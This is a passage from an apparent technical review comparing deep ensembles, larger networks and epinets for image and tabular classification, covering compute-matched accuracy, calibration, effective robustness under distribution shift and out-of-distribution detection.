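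Regularisation changes the best way to split an image classifier into an ensemble. When Chirkova and colleagues used data augmentation and tuned weight decay and dropout for each network size, the best split had fewer, larger networks than without these measures. More careful tuning mostly improved the single networks, but splitting still helped. Ruben and colleagues, who also tuned the strength of feature learning, found that a ResNet18 of similar size lost accuracy with every split. Some of the advantage of splitting reported in 2020 may therefore come from large networks that were not fully tuned. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* contains a hint of this too. Beyond a certain member size, ensembles of larger networks had worse log-loss than ensembles of smaller ones, and the researchers suspect that too little regularisation was the cause.

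*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) provides a more direct test by training networks on fresh data. The networks saw each image once from CIFAR-5m, a collection of five million CIFAR-like images. That is about half as many image views as in the CIFAR experiments of 2020, but a hundred times as many distinct images. Ensembles of narrow networks had a higher loss than a single wider network. At large widths, neither ensembling nor further widening helped much, because all the networks made nearly the same predictions. On ImageNet, with four passes and heavy augmentation, the bias of narrow networks was even larger. The researchers did not match compute, but they report that even large ensembles of narrow networks still performed worse than wider networks.

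Reusing data alone did not reverse the result. With repeated passes over 200,000 clean images, test performance still barely varied with seed or width among wide networks. But when Vyas and colleagues cut the data to 50,000 images and gave half of them noisy labels, the networks overfitted, seed variance grew, and some ensembles of narrower networks outperformed ensembles of wider ones. Extra ensemble members are therefore most likely to be worth their compute on small or badly labelled datasets.

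Even with fixed data, whether an ensemble beats a single network can depend on how large a single network the researchers try. In a simulation from *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), widening one model works better at low budgets and ensembling works better at higher ones, as in the image studies, provided the single model's width is at most 256, the value the simulation uses for the amount of data. With widths up to sixteen times that, the widest single model overtakes ensembles of up to 32 members of width 256 at large budgets. An ensemble that beats the largest network in a study may therefore lose to a much larger one. *Pre-training under infinite compute* also reports an advantage for ensembles when language models are trained repeatedly on a fixed text, but there the advantage held in the extrapolation to unlimited size.

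### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Many teams now take a network pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it on their own images. This weakens the case for ordinary ensembles. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) point out in *Asymmetric Duos* that copies fine-tuned from the same network tend to end up with similar weights, so they disagree less and averaging their predictions helps less. Using two copies of a large network also doubles the compute.

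Their alternative is to pair the large network with a much smaller one that was pretrained separately. For example, a network that uses 15 billion FLOPs and reaches 84.1% accuracy on ImageNet could be paired with one that uses 1.6 billion and reaches 79.7%, which adds about 11% to the compute. The pair's raw scores are a weighted sum of the two networks' raw scores, with weights chosen to minimise log-loss on held-out data. If the small network doesn't help, its weight can fall to zero. Accuracy improved consistently once the small network added at least 10% to the compute. With equal weights, adding a very small network made the results significantly worse.

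Zhou and colleagues compare each pair only with the large network by itself, so they don't show that adding the small network is better than making the large one 10 or 20% larger. The small network may not need to add much accuracy to be the better choice, however. At the rate of improvement between EfficientNet-B5 and B7, 15% more compute would add less than 0.1 points of accuracy.

An experiment on chest X-rays shows how much the choice of pretraining matters. Seelaboyina and Khan (2026, *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model...*) compared five networks pretrained on ImageNet with EVA-X-S, a single small network pretrained on about 520,000 chest X-rays. They fine-tuned all six to recognise 14 findings and scored each by the chance that it ranks an X-ray with a finding above one without it, averaged over the findings.

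| | Score | Parameters | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-X-S, with its own training settings | 0.828 | 22 million | 0.23 ms |
| Five-network ensemble, with shared settings | 0.814 | 217 million | 1.81 ms |
| Five-network ensemble, with EVA-X-S's settings | 0.817 | 217 million | 1.81 ms |
| EVA-X-S, with shared settings | 0.798 | 22 million | 0.23 ms |

With suitable settings, the single network did better than the ensemble in about an eighth of the running time. With the settings first chosen for the ensemble, it did worse. Adding the best ImageNet network to EVA-X-S raised the score by only 0.0013, a gain the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The budget leaves out pretraining, which requires no compute from a hospital that downloads the network but a great deal from whoever trains it. The comparison is also better evidence about the effect of relevant data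 than about the effect of size, since the better network was one of the smallest.

Results are similar for networks that handle spreadsheet-like data. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* compares six pretrained networks and six ways of combining them on 153 datasets. Only one combination beat the best single network, by 0.18 percentage points, and it needed 253 times the compute. Two other combinations tied with the best single network, and three were significantly worse. This is probably because the six networks make nearly the same mistakes. Their average Q-statistic was 0.961, where 0 means two classifiers' errors are unrelated and 1 means they overlap as much as possible. For example, two networks would have a Q of about 0.96 if, out of 100 inputs, both were right on 83, both were wrong on 9, and only one was right on the other 8, four each. When errors overlap this much, averaging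 can change the outcome on very few inputs.

One of the losing combinations was called a "deep ensemble", but it only reran the same pretrained networks with the data in a different order. Separate pretraining gives better results. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) pretrained several copies of TabICLv2, the best single network in the other test, from different seeds. Their predictions still differed after the researchers increased the model size, and averaging up to eight copies consistently improved log-loss over that of the average copy. However, an eight-member ensemble takes eight times as much compute to run as a single copy.

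## Whether ensembles add robustness beyond their accuracy

On ordinary test images, an ensemble can be either more or less accurate than a larger network with the same compute, depending mainly on size and data. But many teams choose ensembles because they expect the members to disagree more on unfamiliar data, and expect this disagreement to protect the ensemble in a way no single network can match. If they are right, an ensemble could be worth its compute even when a larger network is just as accurate.

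### The case for disagreement

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then tested them on letters, for which a good model should spread its probability over many digits. The predictions for letters became more spread out as the ensemble grew. The members' predictions differed more for letters that look unlike any digit, and differed least for the letter I, which looks like a 1.

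In a much larger test, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images at five intensities each. Ensembles of ten networks were the most accurate of the methods compared, and their calibration worsened least as the distortions got stronger. The table gives the expected calibration error across all the distorted test sets.

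| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Single network after temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped less as the shift grew, because engineers tune its constant on ordinary data. It can make a large network's confidence well-calibrated on familiar inputs, but does not guarantee this on unfamiliar ones.

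*Shifts*, a 2021 benchmark paper, gives the usual explanation for results like these, which is that each ensemble member may learn its own misleading correlations and averaging cancels some of their effect. But an ensemble is also more accurate than its members on ordinary data, and a more accurate model usually does better on shifted data too. To show that disagreement among members adds robustness beyond this, researchers first have to subtract the gain that accuracy explains.

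### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example of two models. The first is 80% accurate on ordinary data and 75% accurate on shifted data, and the second is 90% and 76% accurate. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To judge whether either result is unusual, we need to know how models with the same ordinary accuracy normally perform on shifted data.

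They plotted 78 standard ImageNet networks, with accuracy on the original test set on one axis and accuracy on ImageNetV2 on the other. ImageNetV2 is a newer test set whose creators closely followed the original collection procedure. Every network did worse on it, yet the points fell almost exactly on a straight line once both axes were on a logit scale, which stretches the ends of the accuracy range. Effective robustness is the distance above that line:

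effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy),

where β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts.

Suppose single networks with 90% ordinary accuracy typically reach 80% on shifted data, and those with 92% typically reach 83%. If ensembling raises ordinary accuracy from 90% to 92% and shifted accuracy from 80% to 83%, it improves robustness in the everyday sense, but its effective robustness is zero, because a single network with 92% ordinary accuracy would typically do equally well. If the ensemble instead reached 85% on shifted data, its effective robustness would be two points.

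Most of the techniques that Taori and colleagues tested left networks on the line. The main exceptions were some networks trained on far more data, three of which exceeded the predicted accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Effective robustness alone does not make a technique useful. Networks trained to resist deliberately altered images exceeded the prediction for difficult video frames by 6.7 points on average, but among networks of one common design, ResNet-50, that training lowered accuracy on the same frames by 8.5 points.

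*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to more than 3,000 models and several kinds of shift. For 949 models trained on CIFAR-10, a line explained 99.1% of the variation in transformed accuracy on CINIC-10, a dataset with the same classes but images from another source. The fit was nearly as close for satellite photographs from later years. Changing a model's size, regularisation or training time moved it along the line but not off it. A larger network therefore gains accuracy on shifted data at the rate the line predicts, and an ensemble adds robustness beyond its accuracy only if it lies above the line.

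### Ensembles on the single-model line

Abe and colleagues tested this with 137 CIFAR-10 networks from Miller and colleagues and the 78 standard ImageNet networks from Taori and colleagues. They also trained ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five seeds each. For each design, they left out one seed at a time to form five ensembles of four networks.

The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks. Separate lines fitted to the two groups had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. The relationship between ordinary and shifted log-loss was more curved, but ensembles still followed the same trend as single networks, as they did for the Brier score.

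A network's expected calibration error on ordinary data is a poor predictor of its calibration error on shifted data, so there is no trend line to compare ensembles with. Abe and colleagues instead used the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy. By this measure, ensembles were no better calibrated on shifted data than single networks with similar calibration on ordinary data. The comparison is less clear for ImageNet, where the networks split into two groups, one much better calibrated under shift than the other.

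Four copies of one design might be too alike, so Abe and colleagues also sorted their networks by accuracy and formed ensembles of four from each band, mixing designs and training methods. These ensembles did not rise above the line either. One reason may be that different designs still make similar mistakes. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), six brain-scan classifiers of different designs made largely the same mistakes, and all six misclassified the same 52 of about 1,600 test images. No ensemble with weights fitted on held-out data was significantly more accurate than the best single model, although a simple average had the best calibration of any method.

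*Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) proves, in a simplified model of distribution shift, that an ensemble lies no further from the line than its members do on average. The paper presents this as an advantage, but it also means that if every member lies on the line, the ensemble does too.

### What disagreement adds on shifted data

Abe and colleagues also tested the belief about disagreement directly. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, which is zero when the model is certain. An ensemble's uncertainty equals the average uncertainty of its members plus their disagreement, measured as variance. In the earlier example, four members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. Their uncertainties are 0.18, 0.32, 0.48 and 0.18, which average 0.29. Adding their variance of 0.19 gives 0.48, the uncertainty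 of the ensemble's averaged prediction.

If members disagree more because data are unfamiliar, they should do so even when each member is no less certain than usual. The researchers tested this in three steps:

1. For every ordinary and shifted image, they calculated the members' average uncertainty and their disagreement.
2. They estimated the typical disagreement at each level of average uncertainty, separately for ordinary and shifted images.
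3. They compared the two curves.

The curves were nearly identical. Across the designs and datasets, the differences were a few percentage points, statistically insignificant, or both. Members disagreed more on shifted images overall, but only because the individual members were uncertain about more of those images. The test can detect a difference, since a Gaussian process showed extra variance on unfamiliar inputs after a similar adjustment.

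Disagreement still makes an ensemble less overconfident than its members, since it adds to the total uncertainty. But disagreement does not provide a separate signal that the data have changed. On average, the members' own uncertainty indicates such a change about as well.

A similar adjustment weakens the case that disagreement helps groups of language models that vote on answers. In an exploratory analysis, *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) uses five diversity measures to predict how much a group gains from voting. None of the five materially improves the prediction once every member's accuracy is known. The analysis does not use shifted data.

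Abe and colleagues tested shifted images only from known classes, so their experiments do not cover cases like the letters shown to digit classifiers. Detecting unknown inputs can depend on more than performance on ordinary data. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares ordinary ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks, in which each member represents a range of possible weights. With 10 or 20 members, the Bayesian ensembles were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but worse on ordinary data. A team might accept that trade if missing an unfamiliar input would have serious consequences.

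### Which images improve

An ensemble and a larger network could have the same average score but improve predictions on different images. To check, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a WideResNet-18-4, which had a nearly equal Brier score. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18. For example, if the single ResNet-18 scores 1.2 on an image, the ensemble 0.5 and the wide network 0.4, the gains are 0.7 and 0.8.

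The two sets of gains correlated at 0.81 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. An ensemble of VGG-11 networks, paired with the same wide network and tested on CINIC-10, gave a similar result.

Part of this correlation is automatic. Both gains are measured from the same small network's score, so both tend to be large on images where that network did unusually badly. The researchers therefore compared pairs of ensembles and pairs of single networks with matched performance. The ensemble and the wide network were about as similar to each other as two ensembles or two single networks were, which is stronger evidence than the correlation itself. This result also agrees with the theory of random-feature models.

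### From equal performance to equal compute

These experiments match models on performance rather than compute, so they do not show that a larger network is a better use of compute than an ensemble. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, and note that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

If a larger network and an ensemble both lie on the line, a team with a fixed compute budget can choose between them by their accuracy on ordinary images. Two EfficientNet-B5 networks match one B7 on ordinary images with 45% fewer FLOPs, so they should also match it on shifted images. At the small end of the family, where a larger network is more accurate than an ensemble for the same compute, it should also be more robust. These are inferences from two separate sets of experiments, and they are only as reliable as the line is for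 the shift in question.

One earlier result does not fit this pattern easily. Ovadia and colleagues suspected that their ensembles did better only because they had more capacity, so they trained single networks with twice as many filters per layer. On CIFAR-10 images with medium to strong distortion, these networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples a network's arithmetic, while the ensembles used ten times as much, so the comparison favored the ensembles. Even so, if the fourfold increase raised accuracy on undistorted images, it should have helped somewhat on distorted ones.

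The type of shift may explain part of the conflict. Miller and colleagues found that results follow the line much less closely for some artificial distortions, especially Gaussian noise, than for newly collected photographs. The calibration result is less surprising, because expected calibration error on ordinary data does not predict expected calibration error on shifted data even among single networks. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that a deep ensemble had better accuracy and calibration than a single ResNet-18 on the most strongly distorted CIFAR-10 images, where the single network's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 55.8%. This comparison does not settle the matter, because all the methods used ResNet-18 and none used a larger network.

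Abe and colleagues limit their conclusions to neural networks. They suspect that many of their results arise because these networks have enough capacity to fit their training data exactly. They do not expect the same pattern from ensembles of weak models, such as random forests, which average many simple decision trees.

### Members that rely on different cues

Averaging can correct an image that every member gets wrong. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, illustrate this with two networks that classify dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also relies on the background and the other on the fur. In the training photographs, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. The networks then see a brown dog on grass:

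| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Network that uses the fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two networks predict different wrong classes, so the correct class scores highest when their predictions are averaged. If both had relied on the background, the averaged prediction would still have been "cow".

Lin and colleagues studied WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a pretrained network with those of its fine-tuned version. On five shifted versions of ImageNet, the averaged network correctly classified many images that both originals got wrong. Because the result is one network, it takes no more compute to run than either original. The fine-tuned network tended to be overconfident on shifted images and so had too much influence on the average. Training it to limit overconfidence raised average accuracy on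 the five datasets by about 1.9 points.

Lin and colleagues point out that copies trained from different seeds can also learn different features. In the experiments by Abe and colleagues, however, any such differences did not make ensembles more robust than their accuracy would predict. Deliberately mixing training methods may work better. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combine a standard network with one trained for robustness, for example by discouraging it from using misleading cues. They adjust each network's temperature until its average confidence matches its accuracy on ordinary held-out data, then average the two sets of probabilities. Without the adjustment, an overconfident network could outweigh a more accurate one. The table gives average accuracy over 11 natural shifts.

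| | Ordinary data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust network | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble of both | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The ensemble beats both members on both kinds of data. Kumar and colleagues explain this with an example in which the training photographs of bears show black bears and sloth bears, while the shifted ones show brown bears and polar bears. A standard network may have learned to rely on a sloth bear's shaggy mane. When the mane is missing, that network's output favors no answer strongly, so the robust network's output determines the ensemble's prediction.

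The method works less well if a cue starts to point to the wrong class, because the standard network is then confidently wrong. The ensemble's accuracy falls between those of its members, as Kumar and colleagues confirmed on three datasets built to reverse the cues. Much of the gain on natural shifts comes from the robust member's special training, since that network alone is 7.1 points better than the standard one on shifted data. Comparing the pair with its two members does not show whether a single robust network with twice the compute would do as well.

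### A planted shortcut

In *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Hidayat (2026) tests ensembles on images with deliberately misleading backgrounds. Hidayat placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits on CIFAR-10 photographs and gave each digit its own set of photographs. A network could therefore get every training image right by memorising the backgrounds and ignoring the digits. In the main test, Hidayat swapped the sets, so that a 3 might appear on a photograph that had always appeared with a 7 during training.

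Memorising the photographs is an easy shortcut when there are only a few per digit, but with many it becomes easier to learn the digits. The networks were LeNets, which are small, with about 62,000 parameters. With four photographs per digit, a single LeNet classified 37.5% of the swapped images correctly, and an ensemble of eight reached only 42.1%. With eight photographs, accuracy rose from 71.3% for one network to 88.4% for the ensemble. With 32 or more, a single network was already above 91%, leaving little room for the ensemble to improve.

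At eight photographs per digit, ensembling reduced the share of images on which the model named the background's digit from 26.9% to 16.3%. Results in this middle range also varied most with the choice of members, which suggests that the random seed partly determines how much a network relies on the background. Averaging can cancel some mistakes when members differ in this way, but not when nearly every member follows the background, because they all make the same mistake.

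Accuracy on unswapped images was high throughout, so the 17-point gain looks like effective robustness. But Hidayat did not fit a line across models, and when ordinary accuracy is already high, small differences in it can accompany large differences in accuracy on shifted data. The gain also depended on the training loss, reaching at most 5.3 points with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

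The study includes one comparison at a matched budget, between two 16-layer Wide ResNets with 349,000 parameters in total and one 28-layer network with 369,000. With 16 photographs per digit, the single network was 25.4 points more accurate on the swapped images, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.4 to 42.5 points. The interval is wide partly because there were few runs. Hidayat also excluded results with less than 90% accuracy on unswapped images, which removed 6 of the 20 results for the smaller design at this setting and 1 of 10 for the larger.

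Other results from the same study favour small networks. With eight photographs per digit, the 28-layer network reached 26.6% on the swapped images and a single 16-layer network 13.0%, both far below a single LeNet. Hidayat suggests that higher-capacity networks can memorise more backgrounds, so they keep using the shortcut for longer. Eight LeNets have about 496,000 parameters in total, somewhat more than the 28-layer network, and were more than three times as accurate. The designs differ in more than size, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of ensembling, but it shows that extra capacity can increase reliance on a shortcut.

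### When ordinary accuracy is a poor guide

On real data, ordinary accuracy can also fail to predict accuracy under shift. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from a new one. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Large differences remained after the researchers averaged each model's results over ten training runs, so random seeds cannot fully explain them. For a shift like this, a team cannot choose a larger network or an ensemble on ordinary accuracy alone and needs test images from the new hospital.

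*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that when models memorise wrongly labelled examples and the data contain irrelevant features, models with higher ordinary accuracy can have lower accuracy on shifted data. Larger models can make this problem worse. Under these conditions, using compute to raise ordinary accuracy can reduce robustness, and cleaning the labels may be a better use of the budget.

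## Epinets against larger networks and ensembles on shifted images

An uncertainty head needs far less compute than extra ensemble members, so even a small gain in robustness could justify it. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such head, the epinet, as a way to get the benefits of a very large ensemble from a single trained network. Researchers at Google's DeepMind have compared the epinet with both larger networks and ensembles on shifted images.

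### How an epinet works

Osband and colleagues start with a trained image classifier and freeze its weights. For ImageNet, their system then classifies a photograph as follows:

1. The base network processes the photograph once. It outputs its usual raw score for each class, and the epinet also receives the activations of its last hidden layer, called the features.
2. The system draws a random index z, a list of 30 numbers from a standard normal distribution.
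3. A small trainable network, with one hidden layer of 50 units, takes the features and the index and outputs a correction to each raw score.
4. A fixed network, called the prior, outputs a second set of corrections. Its weights keep their random starting values. One part of it has the same design as the trainable network. The other part consists of 30 tiny convolutional networks that process the photograph directly, and each number in the index weights the output of one of them.
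5. The system adds both corrections to the raw scores and converts the totals into probabilities.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 with new indices and averages the probabilities. The ImageNet experiments use 1,000 indices.

Training minimises ordinary log-loss at randomly drawn indices. To predict well at every index, the trainable part has to cancel the prior's random corrections, which it can learn to do on images like those in the training set. On unfamiliar images, the two parts may not cancel, so the prediction varies with the index. This variation corresponds to disagreement between the members of an ensemble.

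As a simplified example, suppose the base network's raw score for "cat" is 1 higher than its score for "dog", and the index z is either +1 or −1. On a familiar photograph, the prior changes this gap by 1.5z and the trainable part changes it by −1.4z, for a net change of 0.1z. The probability of "cat" is then 0.75 or 0.71, depending on z. On an unfamiliar photograph, the trainable part contributes only −0.3z, so the net change is 1.2z and the probability is 0.90 or 0.45. The averages are 0.73 and 0.68, so the two photographs differ much more in the spread of their predictions than in their average.

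Osband and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with normally distributed noise, this spread converges to the exact Bayesian answer as the index gets longer. The proof assumes a linear epinet and training that adds suitable random noise to the labels. They present the result as a sanity check, and it does not cover deep networks.

### What 1,000 samples cost

The base network runs once per photograph, however many indices the system draws. Going by the layer sizes, each index takes about 3.3 million multiplications, while one pass through ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, takes about 4 billion. A thousand indices therefore add about 80% of the compute of one ResNet-50 pass, whereas a thousand-member ensemble would need a thousand passes. This agrees with what Osband and colleagues report, that the samples account for less than half of the total FLOPs. Training the epinet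 takes nine passes over ImageNet, compared with 90 for the base network.

The epinet's trainable part has about 1.6 million parameters, a sixteenth as many as ResNet-50, so a comparison at equal parameter count would be with a slightly larger ResNet-50. With 1,000 epinet samples, ResNet-50 needs nearly as many inference FLOPs as ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers. Ten samples add less than 1% to ResNet-50's compute. Osband and colleagues found that even a small number of samples improved joint predictions, although the predictions kept improving beyond 1,000.

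### Joint predictions

To make a joint prediction for inputs x₁ to x_τ, an epinet computes the probability of a combination of labels as

P(y₁, …, y_τ) = average over z of [p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(y_τ | x_τ, z)].

The system multiplies the probabilities at each index, then averages the products. An ordinary network has no index, so it can only multiply its separate predictions, as if the labels were independent.

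Two coins show the difference. One is fair. The other always lands the same way, but nobody knows which way. For a single toss, the right probability of heads is 0.5 for both coins. For two tosses, the right predictions are:

| | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coin that always lands the same way | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

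An epinet can represent the second coin by giving heads a probability of 1 at half the indices and 0 at the other half. The average probability of two heads is then (1 × 1 + 0 × 0)/2 = 0.5, and that of heads then tails is (1 × 0 + 0 × 1)/2 = 0. If this coin lands heads ten times in a row, the joint log-loss is 0.69 for the prediction in the second row and 6.93 for the fair-coin prediction.

One toss reveals everything about the second coin, whereas the fair coin stays unpredictable however many times it is tossed. Joint predictions can therefore distinguish uncertainty that more data would remove from uncertainty that would remain. This distinction matters when deciding what data to collect, and *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) uses joint log-loss to score predictions of which chatbot answers people prefer.

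The labels of randomly chosen photographs are almost independent, so a small random batch is a poor test of joint predictions. The ImageNet tests therefore use dyadic sampling, a method from *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022). This method picks two photographs, draws ten times from that pair, and scores the joint prediction for the ten labels. One batch might contain six copies of the first photograph and four of the second.

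This test is easier than it looks because each ImageNet photograph has one fixed label, which all its copies share. A single network could lower its joint log-loss without any uncertainty method by predicting one label for each photograph and repeating it for every copy. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on both photographs, this rule lowers the loss from 6.93 to 1.39.

Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well by exploiting the repetition. They also ran a version with each copy randomly cropped and flipped, and the epinet kept its large lead. But the copies still shared a label. A low score therefore shows that a model predicts that near-identical images share a label, a much narrower ability than handling unfamiliar data.

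### Results on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-C

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, adding an epinet to a base network barely changed its accuracy or log-loss, but gave far better joint log-loss than an ensemble of 100 ResNet-50s. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) tested whether these results hold on shifted images. It compared ResNets with 50, 101, 152 and 200 layers, an epinet on each, and ensembles of 1, 3, 10 and 30 ResNet-50s. ResNet-152 takes about as much compute as three ResNet-50s, so the two largest ensembles used far more compute than any single network.

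*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced two of the three test sets, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs of familiar classes, chosen because ResNet-50 gets them wrong. People classify about 90% of them correctly. ImageNet-O has 2,000 photographs of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ResNet-50 assigns each photograph to one of those classes with high confidence. The third test set, ImageNet-C, applies artificial corruptions, such as noise, at five strengths to ordinary test images.

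| Measure | Images | Best option for a given model size | Effect of adding the epinet | Effect of adding more ResNet-50s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | ImageNet-A | Larger network | Little change | No gain |
| Corruption error | ImageNet-C | Larger network | Little change | Smaller gain than from a larger network |
| Calibration error | ImageNet-A | Epinet | Improves | Smaller gain than from the epinet |
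| Calibration error | ImageNet-C | Epinet, narrowly | Improves slightly | Gets worse |
| Log-loss | ImageNet-A | Larger network, with or without the epinet | Improves slightly | No advantage |
| Log-loss | ImageNet-C | Larger network | No gain | Smaller gain than from a larger network |
| Detection | ImageNet-O | Larger network with an epinet | Improves | Improves, but stays behind |
| Joint log-loss | ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C | Epinet, by far | Improves greatly | Stays far behind the epinet |

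Increasing network size improved accuracy and corruption error the most. Corruption error is a network's mistakes on each type of corruption relative to those of AlexNet, an older network, averaged over the types. An epinet's corrections partly average out over many indices, so they seldom change which class ranks first. Even with an epinet, the largest network was less than 10% accurate on ImageNet-A.

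On ImageNet-A, every model's accuracy was below 10%, but average confidence was between 34% and 42%, which Lu and colleagues describe as reasonable. Average confidence was therefore at least 24 percentage points too high, and every model's expected calibration error must have been at least 0.24. The epinet improved calibration, but most of the error remained. However, every model was wrong with more than 95% confidence on fewer than 5% of the images, and the ensembles had the lowest rate.

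On ImageNet-C, the ensembles' calibration got worse as members were added, whereas Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles were much better calibrated than single networks on similar distortions. The training method may explain the conflict. Averaging predictions usually lowers confidence, which improves calibration only if the members are overconfident. These ResNets were trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence by moving a little of the target probability to the wrong classes, so averaging may have made the ensembles underconfident. A temperature tuned on ordinary images raised the ensembles' confidence and did improve the larger ones' calibration on ImageNet-C, but it worsened the calibration of the single networks and epinets.

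The epinet lowered log-loss slightly on ImageNet-A, but by no more than a larger ResNet did. On ImageNet-C, the epinet gave no improvement. Adding ensemble members lowered log-loss there, but using a larger network lowered it further.

Lu and colleagues scored how well each model detected unfamiliar images by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged images that really are unfamiliar, averaged over thresholds. Guessing scores about 17%, because 2,000 of the roughly 12,000 test images are unfamiliar ones from ImageNet-O. The epinet did best, but not much better than guessing. The ResNets and ensembles were on average more confident about the unfamiliar images than the familiar ones. Larger ResNets were more confident about familiar images and less confident about unfamiliar ones than smaller ResNets were.

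The detection test ranked images only by their highest averaged class probability, so it did not use the variation across indices, which is the main thing an epinet adds. Ranking by that variation might work better, but Lu and colleagues did not try it.

The epinet did much better on joint log-loss than both the larger ResNets and the ensembles, as it did on ordinary images. The same caution applies, because the shifted test also repeats photographs whose labels never change.

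### How fair the comparison is

ImageNet-A puts ensembles of ResNet-50s at a disadvantage. Hendrycks and colleagues ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each candidate photograph and discarded the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed this filter, and the final dataset includes 80. If each of 30 new ResNet-50s also gives the correct class less than 15%, their average must be below 15% too. Averaging can therefore help little on these images, whereas the larger ResNets were not used to select them.

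Much of ImageNet-A's difficulty carries over to networks other than ResNet-50, the one used to filter it. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, also scored only about 2%. ImageNet-C was not filtered against ResNet-50, and larger networks still did better on it than ensembles in both corruption error and log-loss, so it gives better evidence for the benefit of size than ImageNet-A does.

Lu and colleagues did not test ensembles of larger networks either. In the EfficientNet experiments by Wang and colleagues, ensembles of small networks did worse than a single larger network, but ensembles of large networks did better. Two ResNet-101s take about as much compute as one ResNet-200, so comparing them would have been a natural way to test whether ResNets follow the same pattern.

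The researchers also did not repeat the training, so they could not measure how much the results depend on the random seed. The large gap in joint log-loss is unlikely to be due to chance, but the small gains in calibration and detection could be. Compute also matters when judging the small gains, because the results are plotted against model size, which hides most of the compute needed to draw 1,000 samples. At equal inference FLOPs, the alternative to an epinet on ResNet-50 is ResNet-101, which improves accuracy as well as log-loss.

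More training data had already made a much bigger difference than any of these options. In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019), a network first trained on Instagram photographs reached 61% on ImageNet-A. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) found that accuracy on ImageNet-A rises quickly once a network passes 80% on ordinary ImageNet.

### Later tests of epinets

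Other researchers have since compared epinets with ensembles on CIFAR-10 images and found results less favourable to epinets overall. None of the tests below includes a larger base network, so they are relevant only to the choice between an epinet and an ensemble.

In *Perturb and Correct*, Quint (2026) tested detection with a ResNet-18 and scored it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, given here as a percentage.

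| | Epinet | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.76% | 96.56% |
| Detection of similar images, such as CIFAR-100 | 88.07 | 91.10 |
| Detection of very different images, such as handwritten digits | 92.16 | 94.63 |

This reverses the order on ImageNet-O, possibly because Quint's test images were not selected to fool the ensemble's members. The tuning may also have hurt the epinet. Quint chose the strength of its prior by ordinary log-loss on familiar data. On synthetic problems, Osband and colleagues had found that a weaker prior improves ordinary predictions, but that too weak a prior damages joint ones. The ensemble also used about five times as much compute for training. A simple detector based on a single network's features did about as well as the epinet on similar images and better on very different ones.

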